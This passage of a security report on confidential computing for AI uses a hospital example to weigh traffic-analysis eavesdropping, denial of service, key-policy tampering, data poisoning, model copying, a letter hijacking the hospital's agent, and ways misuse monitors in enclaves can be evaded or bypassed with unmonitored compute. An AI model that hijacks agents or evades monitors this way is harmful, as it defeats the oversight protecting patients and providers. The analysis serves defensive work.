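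Other researchers have got further against services with defences. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chat service and found only one with full defences. The attacker first uses the same service as an ordinary customer and records many conversations along with their traffic. When a victim's traffic arrives, the attacker finds the most similar recordings, has a language model write text that fits both the recordings and the observed sizes, and repeatedly refines the guess. On medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. The average success rate of 95% sounds worse than it is, because a guess counts as a success if it is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original.

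*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) uses 60,000 recorded conversations with ten small open models. From encrypted traffic alone, the researchers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. They report 76.7% accuracy for the type of question, although their standard classifier reached only 67.4% on the responses alone. Guessing the type would be right 16.7% of the time. They could also infer the task of a team of AI agents by watching just one agent, with 66.5 to 78% accuracy across ten tasks. The attacker in these laboratory tests had a complete list of the possible answers, so a real eavesdropper would do worse.

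*OTRO* (2026) notes that the host can also see the prompt's length, even when the model runs in an enclave, and proposes sorting requests into a few standard lengths.

Sending messages of equal size with fixed timing is a stronger defence than random padding. For the intensive-care prediction, this adds almost no overhead, because the answer is one number and every reply can be the same size. For a chat, the enclave could hold the answer until it is complete and round its length up to the next 4 kilobytes. Doctors would wait longer for the first word, and an eavesdropper would still learn roughly how long the answer was. The enclave can help in one way, by padding the messages before the host sees them.

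### Denial of service

The cloud provider can always stop an enclave. Forough and colleagues list less obvious ways to disrupt one, such as refusing to schedule the VM, slowing its processor or GPU, and delaying the attestation service.

Attestation also adds services that can fail. Suppose the hospital's program needs the cloud machine, the verifier, the identity pool and the key service, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are up together 99.6% of the time, which means 35 hours of downtime a year instead of about nine for the cloud machine alone. Actual downtime is lower because a running program needs the other three services only when it starts or renews its access. Keeping a spare enclave running reduces it further.

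Users can also slow the service. Many systems speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies inputs designed to make this process inefficient, which reduces the number of requests the server can handle. An attacker needs only a valid login. Per-request time limits and per-user quotas reduce the damage, and zero-trust access control lets the developer cut off the account.

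The hospital needs a second provider or its own machines to protect itself against the cloud company. During training, it should save encrypted copies of the weights outside the cloud company's control, so that a stoppage loses hours of work rather than the whole ten-day run. It also has to record which copy is the latest, because the operator could otherwise hand back an old one. Doctors need a way to assess patients without the model, regardless of the contract's terms.

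### People who can change the policy

An administrator who can edit a key's release policy can get the key, as the case of the stolen cloud login showed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention several ways for an attacker to get that power, including tricking or recruiting an administrator, infecting their computer, or finding a leaked access token. The enclave can't prevent this, because the key service enforces whatever policy it is given.

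Zero trust is most useful against this threat. Besides two-person approval, the hospital can grant editing rights for an hour at a time and alert the security team whenever a policy changes. But whoever administers the approval system can usually turn it off.

Splitting the key removes this single point of failure. Google Cloud describes a scheme in which several owners each hold a share and only an authorised workload in a confidential VM can put the key together. For two shares, the hospital picks a random string K1 as long as the key K, and computes

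```
K2 = K XOR K1
```

The IT department guards key share K1 and the privacy office guards K2, each with its own policy and administrators. The training program collects both shares and recovers the key K as K1 XOR K2, where XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. An attacker who rewrites one policy gets a random string that reveals nothing about K. Splitting the key reduces availability, since either department can now block a job and losing either share makes the records unreadable. The hospital should keep offline backups of both shares, in different places.

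### Does hiding prompts also hide abuse?

If the developer can't read prompts, it also can't see when a thief with a doctor's login is copying the model by asking it thousands of questions. The provider of a general chatbot would also be unable to see fraud, attempts to build weapons and much other misuse. Some people conclude that society has to choose between private AI and safe AI.

Gloria Z disputes this in a post written as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, though the post doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. Gloria Z argues that preventing misuse requires every request to pass through certain checks, but doesn't require a person to read the requests. The enclave can run safety classifiers, access controls and logging around the model, and attestation can show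 an auditor that they are present. A second private system can assess the conversations that the enclave flags.

Tetali of OpenAI also argues, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that confidential computing can support safety measures as well as privacy. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a monitoring protocol in which the provider and the user sign a plan specifying what the monitor may look for, and an open-source classifier in an enclave carries it out. Both must sign again to change the plan. The protocol addresses a concern in the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, which lists abuse monitoring among the things that users of private AI still have to trust.

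A classifier can detect the same things inside an enclave as outside it, so private AI can still be monitored. Whether the monitoring is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of them abusive, and the classifier catches nine but also flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, or about 1,000. If staff read every flagged conversation, the service isn't very private. If a second classifier in the enclave keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, staff see about 18 conversations a day, ten of them innocent. That is a reasonable compromise, though the second classifier is more likely to misjudge a conversation that the first one misjudged.

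The provider can't reread old conversations after discovering a new kind of abuse unless the enclave stores them in encrypted form and the agreed plan allows it. Publishing the classifier lets users check its scope, but it also lets abusers test prompts against it until some get through.

Gloria Z also describes problems with the proposal. The measurement has to cover every setting that could disable the monitor, and WhatsApp's unmeasured variables show how easily developers miss one. Someone has to confirm that the monitoring code works. All parties have to trust the chipmakers, which is especially hard for rival governments.

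The biggest problem is that a data centre can run a second, unmonitored VM without affecting the first VM's quote. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre could perform 10^24 calculations in about 100 days, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. Power readings, network records and surprise checks might expose the hidden work, but no settled method exists.

The risk that someone runs the model outside the monitor depends on who holds the weights. If the developer's key server releases them only to the monitored program, the cloud company can't run the model in a second VM, so the monitor protects the developer quite well. But a company or government that owns its model can run a copy wherever it likes, so a treaty can't rely on attestation alone to detect cheating.

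The hospital and the developer could agree on a narrow monitor that counts each doctor's questions and looks for patterns typical of copying. It would report only the account and the reason for the alarm, so the hospital could investigate without showing the developer any patient's details.

### The threats in the running example

| Threat | Does the enclave help? | Does zero-trust access control help? | What else the parties need |
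|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code leaks records | Only by fixing which code runs | Yes, by restricting where the program can connect | Review of every input and output, tests with hostile input |
| A partner uploads malformed or skewed data | No, although attestation can show that the program adds noise | Little, because the partner is allowed to upload | Careful parsing, differential privacy, a budget that the operator can't reset |
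| Someone poisons the training data | No | Partly, by limiting and logging who can edit records | Trusted test records, training with and without each contributor |
| A customer copies the model through its answers | No | Partly, by tying questions to a person and limiting their number | Less detailed answers |
| Answers reveal who was a patient | No | Partly, by limiting who can ask | Differential privacy in training, tests with invented patients |
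| A letter hijacks the hospital's agent | No | Yes, if each credential covers one small task | Fixed rules outside the model, human approval |
| An eavesdropper infers a doctor's question | Only if its code pads the messages | No | Messages of equal size at fixed times |
| The cloud company stops the service | No, and attestation adds services that can fail | No | A second provider, saved copies of the weights, a manual procedure |
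| A user slows the service | No | Yes, through quotas and blocked accounts | Time limits on each request |
| An administrator changes the key policy | No | Yes, through second approvers and short-lived rights | A split key, alerts on every change |
| A user abuses the model in private | It hides the abuse, but can also run the monitor | Partly, by identifying the account | A monitoring plan that both parties sign |
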